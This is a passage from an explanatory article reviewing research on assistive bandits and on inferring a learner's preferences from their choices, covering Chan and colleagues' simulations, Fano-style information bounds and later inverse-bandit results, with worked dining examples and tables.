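The length of each phase depends on what is wrong with the person's learning. Someone who explores too little gets a longer exploration phase, and someone who makes slips gets a longer observation phase. For the third person, it is sensible to observe at least two choices. A single choice is right 80% of the time, and two that agree are right 94% of the time. If the two disagree, the network is back at even odds and has reason to keep watching.

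The value of the help varies just as much. Over fifteen mornings, the person who learns quickly averages 13.0 points alone and 14.4 with the assistant's plan. The person with low expectations averages 6.0 alone, because half the time they settle on the drink they don't like. If the assistant makes both drinks for them first, their average rises to 13.9.

Chan's larger experiments, with four-armed bandits, included a simulated person who already explored about as well as possible. An assistant trained to help that person learned to almost never step in.

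## What makes a learner easy or hard to assist?

Forced tries help a wide range of people, but slowly, because the counting rule considers only which option a person has suggested most often. An assistant that knows how someone learns can infer more from each suggestion. How much more depends on the person, and people who learn best on their own don't always make the most informative suggestions.

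### Staying after a win, shifting after a loss

Chan and colleagues show this with win-stay-lose-shift, an old strategy for bandits with yes-or-no rewards. The diner asks for the same dish again if the last meal was good, and for a random other dish if it was bad. Earlier meals don't affect the choice.

This is a poor way to choose dinner alone. In the earlier example, the new dish satisfies 80% of the time and the favourite 55%. On average, the diner stays with the new dish for five meals before a bad one makes them switch, and with the favourite for about 2.2. In the long run they eat the new dish at about 69% of meals, which gives them about 0.077 fewer satisfying meals per visit than always ordering it. This loss never shrinks, because even after a thousand good plates of the new dish, the diner still abandons it after one bad one. An epsilon-greedy diner with ε = 0.1 loses only 0.0125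 in the long run.

Suppose an assistant places the orders and knows the diner follows this rule. The diner reacts to the dish that arrives, whether or not they asked for it. The table uses the same sequence of outcomes as the greedy diner's five weeks, in which the new dish satisfies twice and then disappoints twice.

| Week | Suggestion | What the assistant infers | Its estimate for the new dish | Dish served | Outcome |
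|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | favourite | nothing | 0.50 | new | good |
| 2 | new | meal 1 was good | 0.67 | new | good |
| 3 | new | meal 2 was good | 0.75 | new | bad |
| 4 | favourite | meal 3 was bad | 0.60 | new | bad |
| 5 | favourite | meal 4 was bad | 0.50 | favourite | good |

With the greedy diner, the assistant didn't learn that the third meal was bad until week 5. With this diner, it chooses correctly every week. In week 4 the diner suggests switching, but the assistant serves the new dish again because one bad meal in three still leaves its estimate for the dish above 0.55. It uses the suggestion only as evidence about the last meal.

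Proposition 5 generalises the table. If the diner suggests the dish that just arrived, the last reward was 1, and if they suggest anything else, it was 0. So before each order the assistant has a full record of the dishes it served and the reward from each. A bandit strategy is a rule that turns such a record into the next choice, so the assistant can run any strategy, including the best one. The dishes and rewards then have the same probabilities as if the best strategy were playing alone and could see the rewards, so the expected regret is the same. No pair can do better, as the comparison with a single learner showed.

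The diner is in effect rating every meal as good or bad. The suggestions don't need to make sense as choices. Chan and colleagues point out that a person would be just as easy to help in a yes-or-no bandit if they suggested option 1 after every good outcome and option 0 after every bad one, whichever option had produced it.

Proposition 5 requires rewards to be yes or no. If meals could score anything from one to ten, a request for the same again would show only that the last one was good enough. The assistant also has to hear a suggestion every round and be free to do something else. In the turn-taking and preemptive versions of the game, the assistant hears from the person only by letting them choose, so whenever the person reports a bad meal, the next meal is picked at random. Chan and colleagues found that win-stay-lose-shift is less attractive in these versions.

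The diner must also follow the rule reliably, though occasional lapses do limited damage. If they do the opposite of what the rule requires 10% of the time, they ask for more of a dish with satisfaction rate μ after a fraction 0.1 + 0.8μ of its plates. The better dish still has the higher request rate, but the gap between the two dishes shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20, and the assistant needs about 70% more meals to tell them apart with the same confidence.

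### How much the suggestions must reveal

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every kind of learner. If each of four options is equally likely to be the best, naming the best one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The mutual information between the suggestions and the best option is the number of those bits that the suggestions supply. Proposition 6 concerns an assistant that picks a wrong option in round t with probability at most f. By then, the suggestions must have supplied at least

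(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits,

where N is the number of options.

To see why, imagine someone who has read all the suggestions and knows which option the assistant picked. They can find the best option by asking whether the assistant is right and, if not, which of the other N − 1 options is best. The first answer gives at most one bit. The second gives at most log₂(N − 1) bits and is needed in at most a share f of cases. So the suggestions leave at most 1 + f · log₂(N − 1) bits unknown and must have supplied the rest. Rounding log₂(N − 1) up to log₂ N gives the formula. Chan and colleagues derive it from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

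Identifying the best of four dishes with a 10% error rate takes at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of information. If all four dishes are untried and every satisfaction rate is equally likely, one plate gives only about 0.09 bits about which dish is best, even when the diner reports the outcome perfectly.

With two options, the formula gives −f, which is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. This doesn't mean the problem is easy. The proof allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the assistant is right, but an assistant that is right 90% of the time leaves only about 0.47 bits. With the exact figure, the minimum information required is about 0.53 bits for two options and 1.37 for four. The published formula is also loose for someone who orders out of pure habit, whose suggestions carry no information. It would allow an assistant with four options to be right half the time, when the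 assistant could be right at most a quarter of the time.

Corollary 7 applies the same minimum to the link between the person's experience and their suggestions. The best dish can affect a diner's requests only through what they have eaten and how it went, so the requests can't reveal more about the best dish than about the meals. An assistant can therefore fail because the diner has tasted too little, or because their requests don't reflect what they have tasted. It can fix a lack of tasting by ordering more widely, but it has little power over how clearly the requests reflect the meals. The need to taste widely is also why an assistant that always serves its current best guess can't keep regret growing as slowly as log T, as Chan and colleagues note.

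Meeting the bound is necessary for good help but doesn't guarantee it. The person's suggestions can contain a lot of information that the assistant misreads because it has the wrong model of how the person chooses.

### Five simulated learners

To see how much of this matters in practice, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. Each option's satisfaction rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who always chose the best option would average 40 good outcomes, and someone choosing at random would average 25.

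They used five kinds of learner:

- Epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.1.
- Win-stay-lose-shift.
- Thompson sampling, which goes back to the 1933 work on drug trials. The learner holds a range of beliefs about each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. In the two-dish example, a diner who has tasted the new dish once asks for it again 70% of the time if the plate was good and 20% of the time if it was bad.
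- The upper credible limit (UCL), which adds an uncertainty bonus to each option, much like UCB, and then chooses with some randomness. Researchers use it as a model of how people behave in bandit tasks.
- The Gittins index, which gives each option a score equal to the guaranteed payoff per round that would be just as attractive as trying that option with the freedom to quit. The learner picks the highest score. If each meal counts 90% as much as the one before, an untried dish scores about 0.70, well above its expected rate of 0.50, because a diner can drop a bad dish and keep a good one. After one bad plate the score falls to about 0.50, and after one good plate it rises to about 0.80.

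The Gittins index is the best strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. It is nearly optimal for a game of 50 rounds that count equally. As a baseline, Chan and colleagues added a person who already knows the best option but makes a mistake with probability ε.

The assistant was a neural network with a memory. Each round, it received the last option pulled and the person's new suggestion, and it returned a probability for each option. Chan and colleagues trained one network per type of person by policy optimisation, which means playing many simulated games and adjusting the network towards the choices that led to more reward. They made 100 adjustments, each using 5,000 games. The training procedure used the simulated rewards, but the network never received them as input.

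Assistance with the right model of the learner improved results for every type except the Gittins index. Over 50 rounds, it added 3.75 good outcomes for win-stay-lose-shift, 2.43 for UCL, 2.13 for epsilon-greedy and 0.60 for Thompson sampling. Help cut the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins learner, which did best without help. The experiment supports Proposition 5, with a small shortfall that Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

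The same imperfection shows up with the Gittins learner, who lost 0.71 with help. An assistant could have copied every suggestion and lost nothing, so the network hadn't found the best policy. With help, the Gittins learner ended slightly behind the win-stay-lose-shift learner, who had been far behind when acting alone. In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan says that a standard planner, after hours of running, confirmed that the networks' strategies were optimal in some of the environments, but the Gittins result suggests they weren't optimal in all of them.

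Chan and colleagues then tested whether the information in a learner's early choices predicts how well assistance works. They measured the mutual information between the best option and the first five choices, and compared it with the regret after assistance. For variety, they added epsilon-greedy learners with less randomness, down to none, and versions of Thompson sampling that averaged several draws before choosing. Across twelve learners, the correlation was −0.82, so learners whose early choices revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with help.

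Most of the twelve learners are variants of just two strategies, so they give weaker evidence than twelve unrelated learners would. But within both families, learners are clearly easier to help when their choices are less random. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0 is the plain greedy learner, who gets stuck on the favourite when alone. An assistant that knows this can do the exploring itself, and a greedy learner's reactions to new experiences are easy to interpret because none of them are random.

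### Reading five choices

In another experiment, the assistant could only observe. It saw five choices by a learner and inferred the four satisfaction rates from them, a task Chan and colleagues call the inverse bandit problem. They scored each inference by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true rates. An observer who had seen no choices would score 0, so a negative score means that watching the choices made the estimate worse.

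| Learner | Score with the right model | Score assuming a person who knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The correct model scores highest in every row. A score of 0.95 means the observer assigns the true rates about 2.6 times their initial density. When the person knows the best option, the score is 1.55, or about 4.7 times the initial density. Even the most readable learner therefore reveals much less in five choices than someone with a settled preference.

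For three of the five learners, an observer with the wrong model does worse than one with no evidence. Of these, the paper's text mentions only epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, but the UCL learner has the lowest score of all. Thompson sampling and UCL also score close to zero under the right model, so even an observer who knows exactly how these learners work gets almost nothing from five of their choices.

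### The cost of the wrong model

In the simulations so far, the assistant either knew how the person learned or wrongly assumed that they weren't learning at all. A real assistant would probably know that someone is learning but be wrong about how. Chan and colleagues therefore paired each trained assistant with every type of person. The table shows the change in good outcomes over 50 rounds compared with no help. Each column is the type of person being helped, and each row is the type the assistant trained with.

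| Assistant trained for | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
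| Knows the answer | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The assistant's beliefs matter most for the epsilon-greedy learner, who gains 2.13 good outcomes from an assistant that understands them and loses 3.95 from one that assumes they already know the answer. The two cases differ only in those beliefs, and the gap is about 6 good outcomes in a game where even perfect knowledge earns only 40. Every wrong model harms this learner, so an assistant can help them only if its model is correct.

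Chan and colleagues say that modelling a person's learning, even incorrectly, generally beats assuming that they already know what they want. This holds in 16 of the 20 cases in which the assistant expects the wrong kind of learner. The exceptions are the win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson and UCL learners when the assistant expects a Gittins learner, and the UCL learner when it expects win-stay-lose-shift. A specific but mistaken model of someone's learning can therefore be worse than none. For example, the UCL learner gains 1.28 with an assistant that thinks they aren't learning and loses 1.19 with one that expects win-stay-lose-shift.

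Chan and colleagues also say that an assistant trained for the Gittins learner does harm across the board. That is nearly true, though the UCL learner gains 0.74. The largest loss in that row, 3.09, is for the person who already knows what they want but sometimes slips. They don't explain this, but one likely reason is that a Gittins learner never chooses at random, so an assistant trained on one gets no practice in discounting a stray request.

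A third claim holds up. The assistant trained for an epsilon-greedy learner helps all four learners who aren't already close to optimal, and it slightly helps the person who knows the answer. Averaged over the five learners, it gains about 0.8 good outcomes, while the assistant that assumes a settled preference loses about 1.3. Assuming an epsilon-greedy learner looks like a decent default when the assistant doesn't know how someone learns, though copying is safer.

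Small differences in the table don't mean much, because the training was imperfect. With perfect training, no assistant could beat the one trained for the learner it is helping. Yet the Thompson learner does best with the assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift, and the UCL learner does best with the one trained for Thompson sampling. Both margins are less than 0.1, and the Gittins learner's loss of 0.71 shows that training errors can be several times larger. Errors of that size are still too small to explain the epsilon-greedy learner's swing of 6.

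Results were similar in the turn-taking and preemptive games. In both, helping with the right model lowered the regret of the epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners, while help that ignored learning was worse than no help in almost every case.

### Useful mistakes

People depart from good decision-making in many ways besides lacking experience. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how these departures affect an observer trying to infer what someone wants. They simulated people with biases such as excessive optimism, loss aversion, and neglect of the distant future by altering the standard equation for making a series of decisions. These simulated people knew their own rewards, unlike the learners in the 2019 work.

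In one driving example, a driver who plans well ahead merges into a lane and stays there, whether they like to go fast or slow. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like to go fast, but not if they like to go slow. So an observer can tell which speed a driver prefers only if the driver is short-sighted.

The main experiments used small randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible sets of rewards. Every type of bias except loss aversion, at some strength, made the person's behaviour reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did. The observer needed the right model of the bias to benefit. If it assumed noisy rationality instead, its inferences could be worse than its starting beliefs, as with the learners in the inverse bandit test. An observer that knew the type of bias but only roughly how strong it was still inferred rewards better than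 one that assumed noisy rationality.

One of the more informative types was Boltzmann rationality, in which choices are partly random. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that random learners are harder to help, because the effect of randomness depends on how it relates to value and how long the observer can watch it. Someone who always picks the better of two dishes reveals only which one is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 who picks it 85% of the time also reveals that it is better by about 0.35. An epsilon-greedy person's random choices are equally likely whatever they have eaten, so they add no information and make the other choices harder to interpret. A Thompson learner's randomness does depend on their beliefs, but those beliefs change after each meal, so an assistant sees only one choice from each set of beliefs and can't estimate a frequency.

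Chan, Critch and Dragan conclude that it is probably easier to learn models of people's irrationality than to make people rational. But their evidence comes from simulated people whose biases they wrote themselves, so it is about how useful a good model of someone is, not how hard it is to get one.

### From simulated people to real ones

An assistant could try to learn such a model from data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work, including the assistive bandit, assumed that the robot knows how people learn. They trained a neural network to predict how a person's understanding changes in response to what the person observes. The data contained only people's situations and actions, because nobody can record beliefs directly. The method connects beliefs to actions by assuming that each action is close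 to the best one given what the person believes at the time.

Tian and colleagues tested their method on people steering a robot arm with hand gestures. Twelve participants supplied the data, and ten others took part in the test. The arm had a built-in sideways drift that participants had to learn to correct. Without help, they kept weaving around the intended path. With help, the robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice, and their steering improved significantly faster. When asked afterwards, however, they reported no better performance or understanding than without help. The researchers suggest that attempts of about a minute were too short for participants to feel a difference.

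This is evidence that an assistant can learn a useful model of human learning from a modest amount of real data, at least for a simple physical skill. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the drift had a correct value that the robot knew and had to teach. Tian and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences about how to move the arm could change, but again gave the robot the preference that would work best. In the assistive bandit, nobody has the right answer to teach. Another limit is that the study used one average model for everyone, fitted to young people with technical backgrounds. Tian and colleagues warn that such a network may fail with people unlike those in its data.

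The 2019 paper had no human participants, which Chan now considers a serious weakness. He thinks it would have been much stronger with fewer theorems and simulations and one simple application to real human data, even in a toy setting. He also worries that the paper's setting is too simple to be interesting. The paper uses a neural network to solve the whole problem, so it doesn't explain how to build learning into a practical algorithm, and modelling human learning explicitly is hard. He considers Proposition 4, on what happens when an assistant ignores learning, the main contribution, perhaps along with the use of neural networks to solve the planning problem. Proposition 5, which the paper presented as surprising, now seems fairly obvious to him.

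Chan also thinks that nobody in AI safety has really built on the work, mainly because assistance games are too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers were instead training a reward model on people's stated preferences and then training an AI system to score well on it. In this approach, no human acts alongside the AI, and the training doesn't account for people who are unsure what they want.

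Recent evidence is mixed on how hard it is to assist someone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always bring a person and an assistant to more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint result, even though the person in their model knows their current preference. On the other side, *AssistanceZero* reports an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games mostly involved about ten or fewer. Neither result covers a person who is still finding out what the goal is.

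Chan's criticism of the simple setting is right about practical use, but the simplicity makes it easier to measure how much a wrong model hurts results. With real diners, nobody would know the true satisfaction rates or how each person was learning, so nobody could tell how much of a bad result came from the assistant's mistaken beliefs. In the simulations, changing only those beliefs moved an epsilon-greedy learner's result by 6 good outcomes in 50. Chan still defends the paper's underlying idea that people often have to experience things to find out whether they like them. The paper's account of who is easy to help also predicts that an assistant will do best with people whose next request depends most reliably on how the last one turned out, which experimenters could test with real people.

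## What can an observer infer from watching someone learn?

An assistant that places orders for someone can arrange an experience for them and then see how they react. Many systems can only watch. A shop's sales records may show what each customer bought and when over many years, but the shop can't go back and sell them something else, and the records may not include whether they liked what they bought. A recommendation system has slightly more information because it also records what people turn down.

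Someone who always picks the best option reveals only which one it is, while the choices of someone still learning also give evidence of how much better it is. For example, if a diner goes back to an old favourite thirty times before settling on a new dish, the two were probably hard to tell apart. If they drop one of the dishes after three tries, it was probably much worse.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, trace this idea to Stuart Russell, who asked when he introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Chan and colleagues tried a small version in 2019, with five choices and simulated learners. Guo and colleagues worked out how accurate any observer can be.

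### Timing the last try

In one version of the inverse bandit problem, a learner pulls one of K arms in each of T rounds. An observer sees the sequence of pulls but not the rewards, and has to estimate the average reward of every arm. Adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change how a sensible learner behaves, so the observer can infer only the gaps between the arms' averages from the pulls. The observer is therefore told the best arm's average, but not which arm it belongs to.

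Ranking the arms is easy, because a good learner pulls better arms more often. Estimating how much worse each arm is takes more work, and there is a limit to how well anyone can do it. Take an arm that isn't the best and that the learner tries n times on average. However the observer makes the estimate, there are reward settings for which the expected error is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

Guo and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no rewards with rates between 0.25 and 0.75. Even an observer who saw every reward would have only n noisy readings of that arm, and their average would typically be off by an amount on the order of 1/√n. An observer who sees only the choices can't estimate the rate more accurately.

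With two arms, the learner's regret R is the gap Δ times the number n of pulls of the worse arm. So n = R/Δ, and the observer's error is at least on the order of √(Δ/R). For a given gap, an observer can therefore learn less about the worse arm when the learner's regret is lower.

An observer learns slowly about a worse arm by watching an efficient learner, who tries it only about log T times in T rounds. Halving the error in the observer's estimate of that arm takes four times as many tries, so log T has to quadruple. An observer who has watched 10,000 rounds would need to watch 10¹⁶ in total.

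Some learners explore a lot but reveal nothing about the gaps between arms. Suppose someone tries arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to whichever did best. They may end up with low regret, but the length of the trial period doesn't depend on how the arms compare, so an observer learns only which arm won, not by how much. An observer can infer the gaps only if the learner spends longer on close comparisons than on easy ones.

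Counting pulls isn't enough to infer how much worse one arm is than another, even when the learner is efficient. In theory, an efficient learner pulls a worse arm about log T/Δ² times over T rounds, where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's, so the observer could try to solve for Δ. But the formula holds only up to a constant that differs from arm to arm, and the resulting error doesn't shrink however long the observer watches. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the moment when the learner gives up on an arm.

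Inference is simplest when the learner uses successive elimination. The learner tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops one when its average falls behind the leader's by 2C, where C = √(2 log T / n), T is the total number of rounds, and n is the number of tries each remaining arm has had. The observer can't see the averages but can count the tries, and so can work out that the gap between the averages must have been about 2C when the arm was dropped. If the learner has 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.5 for an arm dropped after 295 tries and about 0.25 for one dropped after 1,180.

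A learner who follows UCB never drops an arm for good, so the observer looks for the last time the learner picked the worse arm before returning to the best one. The worse arm had the higher total (average plus uncertainty bonus) just before that pick, and the best arm had the higher total soon after. The two totals were therefore nearly equal, which means the gap in averages was about the same as the difference in bonuses:

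estimated gap = √(2 log T / n_worse) − √(2 log T / n_best).

Suppose that by this point in a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner has tried the worse arm 210 times and the best arm 9,000 times. The bonuses are 0.296 and 0.045, so the gap is about 0.25.

For both kinds of learner, the error is within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit. An observer who sees only the choices does nearly as well as one who sees the rewards and averages them. With two arms, the guarantee requires T to be at least 64 · log T / Δ². For a gap of 0.25, that means about 9,400 rounds, or 180 years of weekly dinners. The proof needs this condition, but the estimates may be useful sooner.

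The observer also has to know which rule the learner follows. An observer who knows the rule but not the size of the bonus can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, and so can tell, for example, that one dish falls twice as far short of the best as another.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated UCB learners, some of which explored more than others. With two arms worth 1 and 0.5 on average, the method's estimates were more accurate for learners with more regret. Plotted against regret, the squared errors for learners with different amounts of exploration fell on the same line, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the learner had tried them least.

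Guo and colleagues also tried a more practical case, in which engineers have searched for the battery-charging method that gives the longest battery life and someone later wants to know how good all the other methods were. Using lifetimes fitted to real experiments and physical simulations, they found that longer searches improved the estimates even when there were 20 charging methods. A method's performance was easier to estimate when the other methods performed similarly, because the search kept going back to it. The learner was again a UCB program. They note that people are known to randomise their choices, and they leave such learners to later work.

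### Following the changes in behaviour

A separate line of research studies how a learner's policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, changes from one stage to the next as the learner improves. It covers tasks like driving or moving around a grid, where each action affects the next situation the learner faces. An observer who knows how learners use rewards to improve their policies can infer the rewards from these changes.

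Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, 2020) credit Jacq and colleagues with proposing, in 2019, the problem of inferring what a learner wants by watching it learn. Jacq and colleagues assumed that each new policy was better than the last, and that the learner improved it by a particular "soft" method that keeps some randomness in its choices. Ramponi and colleagues object that people make mistakes while learning and sometimes get worse before they get better. They assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would increase the total reward, even if a given step overshoots.

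They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver learning a new circuit, these might be speed and distance from the barrier. Each feature pulls the policy in its own direction, and the learner's actual change is the weighted sum of those pulls. The observer looks for the weights ω that best reproduce the changes, which means minimising

Σ ‖(θ_{t+1} − θ_t) − α_t · G_t · ω‖²

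over the stages t. Here θ_t stands for the settings of the learner's policy, α_t for the size of the learner's step, and G_t for how each feature's total would respond to a change in the settings. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. An observer who sees only behaviour first has to estimate the settings at each stage from a batch of recorded runs, and then estimate the step sizes along with the weights.

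In a simulated grid with five kinds of square, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights from four different learning programs, including some that didn't follow the learning rule it assumes. The older method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one of the four and needed more stages on two others. On two simulated robots, the newer method found good rewards for both, while the older one failed on one. The robot comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer method started with well-chosen features, while the older one had to learn the whole reward function with a neural network.

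*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for known features but required the observer to know the learner's step size. It grouped the learner's runs into bundles of 15 and treated each bundle as the work of a single policy. Larger bundles provide more data but mix together policies that differ more. On a 7 by 7 grid, a new learner trained on the recovered rewards scored as well as the original, averaging 57.8 against 57.5. The outline of the rewards began to appear from the first 750 of 5,000 runs. The estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited, as Guo and colleagues also found for seldom-pulled arms.

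All of this relies on the observer seeing many runs before the learner changes much. A diner may change their mind after a single meal, so the observer may see only one order from each stage of their learning.

### Assuming less about the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee while assuming much less about how the learner works. They assume that each option gives the same reward every time, so one taste of a dish would be enough to learn its value. They leave random rewards as an open question. Their results cover repeated choices from one menu and tasks in which each action changes the situation.

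They consider two models of the learner:

- A no-regret learner, whose total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The learner can use any method that achieves this.
- A Boltzmann-rational learner, who is more likely to pick an option the higher they currently estimate its reward. The estimates start out wrong, but they approach the true rewards quickly enough for their total error to grow more slowly than T.

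If two dishes are worth 0.80 and 0.55 and β is 5, a Boltzmann-rational diner ends up choosing the better dish about 78% of the time. The diner keeps losing an average of about 0.056 per meal compared with always choosing the better dish, whereas a no-regret learner's average loss approaches zero.

The observer updates an estimate of the rewards each round, and there are three ways to score it. The least strict score is the reward someone would lose by acting on the estimate. A stricter one uses KL divergence to compare the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards would produce in a Boltzmann-rational person. The strictest is the largest error in any option's estimated reward. By each measure, the observer succeeds if the average error goes to zero.

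| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Open |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible | Open |
| Every option's reward | Impossible | Possible, once the learner has tried every option |

An observer can recover the best option from a no-regret learner by copying the learner's previous choice. In each round after the first, the observer guesses that this choice is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Anyone acting on that guess would repeat the choice and lose exactly what the learner lost one round earlier. Over rounds 2 to T, these losses add up to the learner's regret through round T − 1, which is at most f(T). The guess in round 1 is arbitrary and adds a loss of at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss is at most f(T) + 1.

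An observer can also find a near-best option by counting which one the learner chooses most often. If there are K options, the learner has picked that one in at least T/K of the T rounds. If it is worse than the best by a gap g, their regret is at least g·T/K. Since their regret is at most f(T), g is at most K·f(T)/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, if a diner choosing between two dishes has missed 50 satisfying meals over a thousand visits, the dish they order most has a chance of satisfying them that is within 0.1 of the best dish's. Counting is safe here because an observer who only watches can't override the learner's exploration.

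The impossibility results also have a short proof. A learner who picks the first of two options in every round has zero regret whether the options are worth 1 and 0 or both are worth 0.5. The record of choices is the same in both cases, so the observer's estimates must be the same too. But the first option is worth 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so in each round the errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.5. Over T rounds, the observer's total error is at least 0.25·T in one of the cases, so watching for longer doesn't help. The choice probabilities are no easier to recover, because with β = 5 a Boltzmann-rational person would pick the first option more than 99% of the time in the first case and half the time in the second.

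This is consistent with Guo and colleagues recovering the gaps from no-regret learners, because their observer knows how the learner explores. A UCB learner would keep going back to the second option, and more often if the options were close, whereas the learner in the proof never does. An observer who knows only that regret stays low can't rule out a learner who was lucky or well informed from the start.

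A Boltzmann-rational learner can't hide in this way, because they choose every option some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the rewards with what they call the averaging strategy. If p(a) is the share of past rounds in which the learner chose option a, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) · [log p(a) − the average of log p over all options] + a constant.

The observer can identify only the gaps between values, so the constant is a convention. With two options, the estimated gap is log(p₁/p₂)/β. A diner with β = 5 who orders the new dish 78% of the time must value it about 0.25 more than the favourite. The observer has to know β to estimate this, because the same orders would mean a gap of about 0.5 if β were 2.5.

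The observer's estimate can be wrong because the observed shares differ by chance from the learner's real probabilities, and because the early choices came from estimates the learner has since corrected. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows like √T, the chance errors make up the larger part of the bound. Both kinds of error are worst for options the learner seldom picks. With β = 5, an option worth 1 less than the best is picked about once for every 148 times the best one is. The formula uses the logarithm of each option's share, which is undefined for an untried option, so the guarantee starts only after the learner has tried everything. With a long menu, that could take most of the time available.

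Once the learner has tried every option, the observer can recover every reward and so can also find the best option. If each estimate is within e of the true reward, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best. A similar argument covers the choice probabilities. A stronger result is still open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the observer can estimate the choice probabilities with a total error on the order of β·√(K·T), counted from the first round and without the penalty for seldom-picked options. They show that this would settle the best-option case too.

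Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2019 paper by Chan and colleagues as being only about assistance, with no learning of the reward function. That overlooks the paper's test of inferring satisfaction rates from five choices, though it offered no guarantees for that test. The 2019 paper did have an assistant who could act, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as something to add to their own setting.

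### Recovering what the learner believes

The guarantees so far depend on the learner eventually being right. The greedy diner who gave up on the new dish after one bad plate never learns that it is better, so nobody could tell this from watching their orders. The orders show only the diner's opinion.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, make that opinion the target. Their observer tries to work out how much better the learner currently thinks one option is than another, whether or not the learner is correct. They study learners who choose at random in a way that reflects their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. The model they invert gives option a the probability

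q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a)),

where μ(a) is the learner's current estimate, σ(a) is their uncertainty about it, v is a fixed S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To invert this, the observer reads backwards along the curve from each option's probability to get z(a) = (μ(a) − κ)/σ(a). Multiplying by σ(a) gives μ(a) − κ, and subtracting one option's value from the other's removes κ, so the believed gap between options 1 and 2 is z(1)·σ(1) − z(2)·σ(2). If beliefs and rewards follow bell curves, the uncertainties depend only on the learner's starting uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and the number of tries, so the observer can calculate them without knowing how any try turned out.

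Suppose the starting uncertainty and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and v is the bell curve's cumulative probability. A learner has tried option 1 nine times and option 2 three times, so their uncertainties are 0.32 and 0.5. If they choose option 1 with probability 0.7, then z is 0.52 for option 1 and −0.52 for option 2, and they believe option 1 is better by about 0.43. If they had tried each option 99 times, the same probability would mean a believed gap of about 0.10. If someone with that much experience still chooses option 2 30% of the time, they must see the options as nearly equal.

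The observer needs only an approximate model of the learner's method, though the error grows with the mismatch between the two. It also needs the learner's choice probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. Petriconi and colleagues suggest watching learners who update their beliefs only after a batch of choices, so that the observer can estimate the probabilities from how often each choice appears in a batch. Larger batches give better estimates but slow down the learner.

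The method also stops working as the learner settles on a choice, because the curve flattens at both ends. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes z by about 0.025. If the true probability is 0.001 and the observer estimates 0.011, z is off by 0.8, about thirty times as much. The observer therefore uses only rounds in which the learner picks something other than their usual choice, and both that option and the usual one had a reasonable chance of being picked. These rounds become rare as the learner makes up their mind.

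In simulations with four options, setting a higher minimum probability made the estimates more accurate but left fewer usable rounds. The batches contained 500 to 2,000 choices, and a person choosing one dinner a week would take nearly ten years to make 500. Petriconi and colleagues also tested the method on Thompson sampling and two other randomised learners, but there the observer had the exact choice probabilities, which no observer of a person would have. The main error they report falls towards zero over time, largely because it counts rounds without usable evidence as having no error. Measured only on the usable rounds, the error levels off.

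### What the observer has to know

The methods differ mostly in how much they ask the observer to know beforehand.

| Method | What it recovers | What the observer must know about the learner |
|---|---|---|
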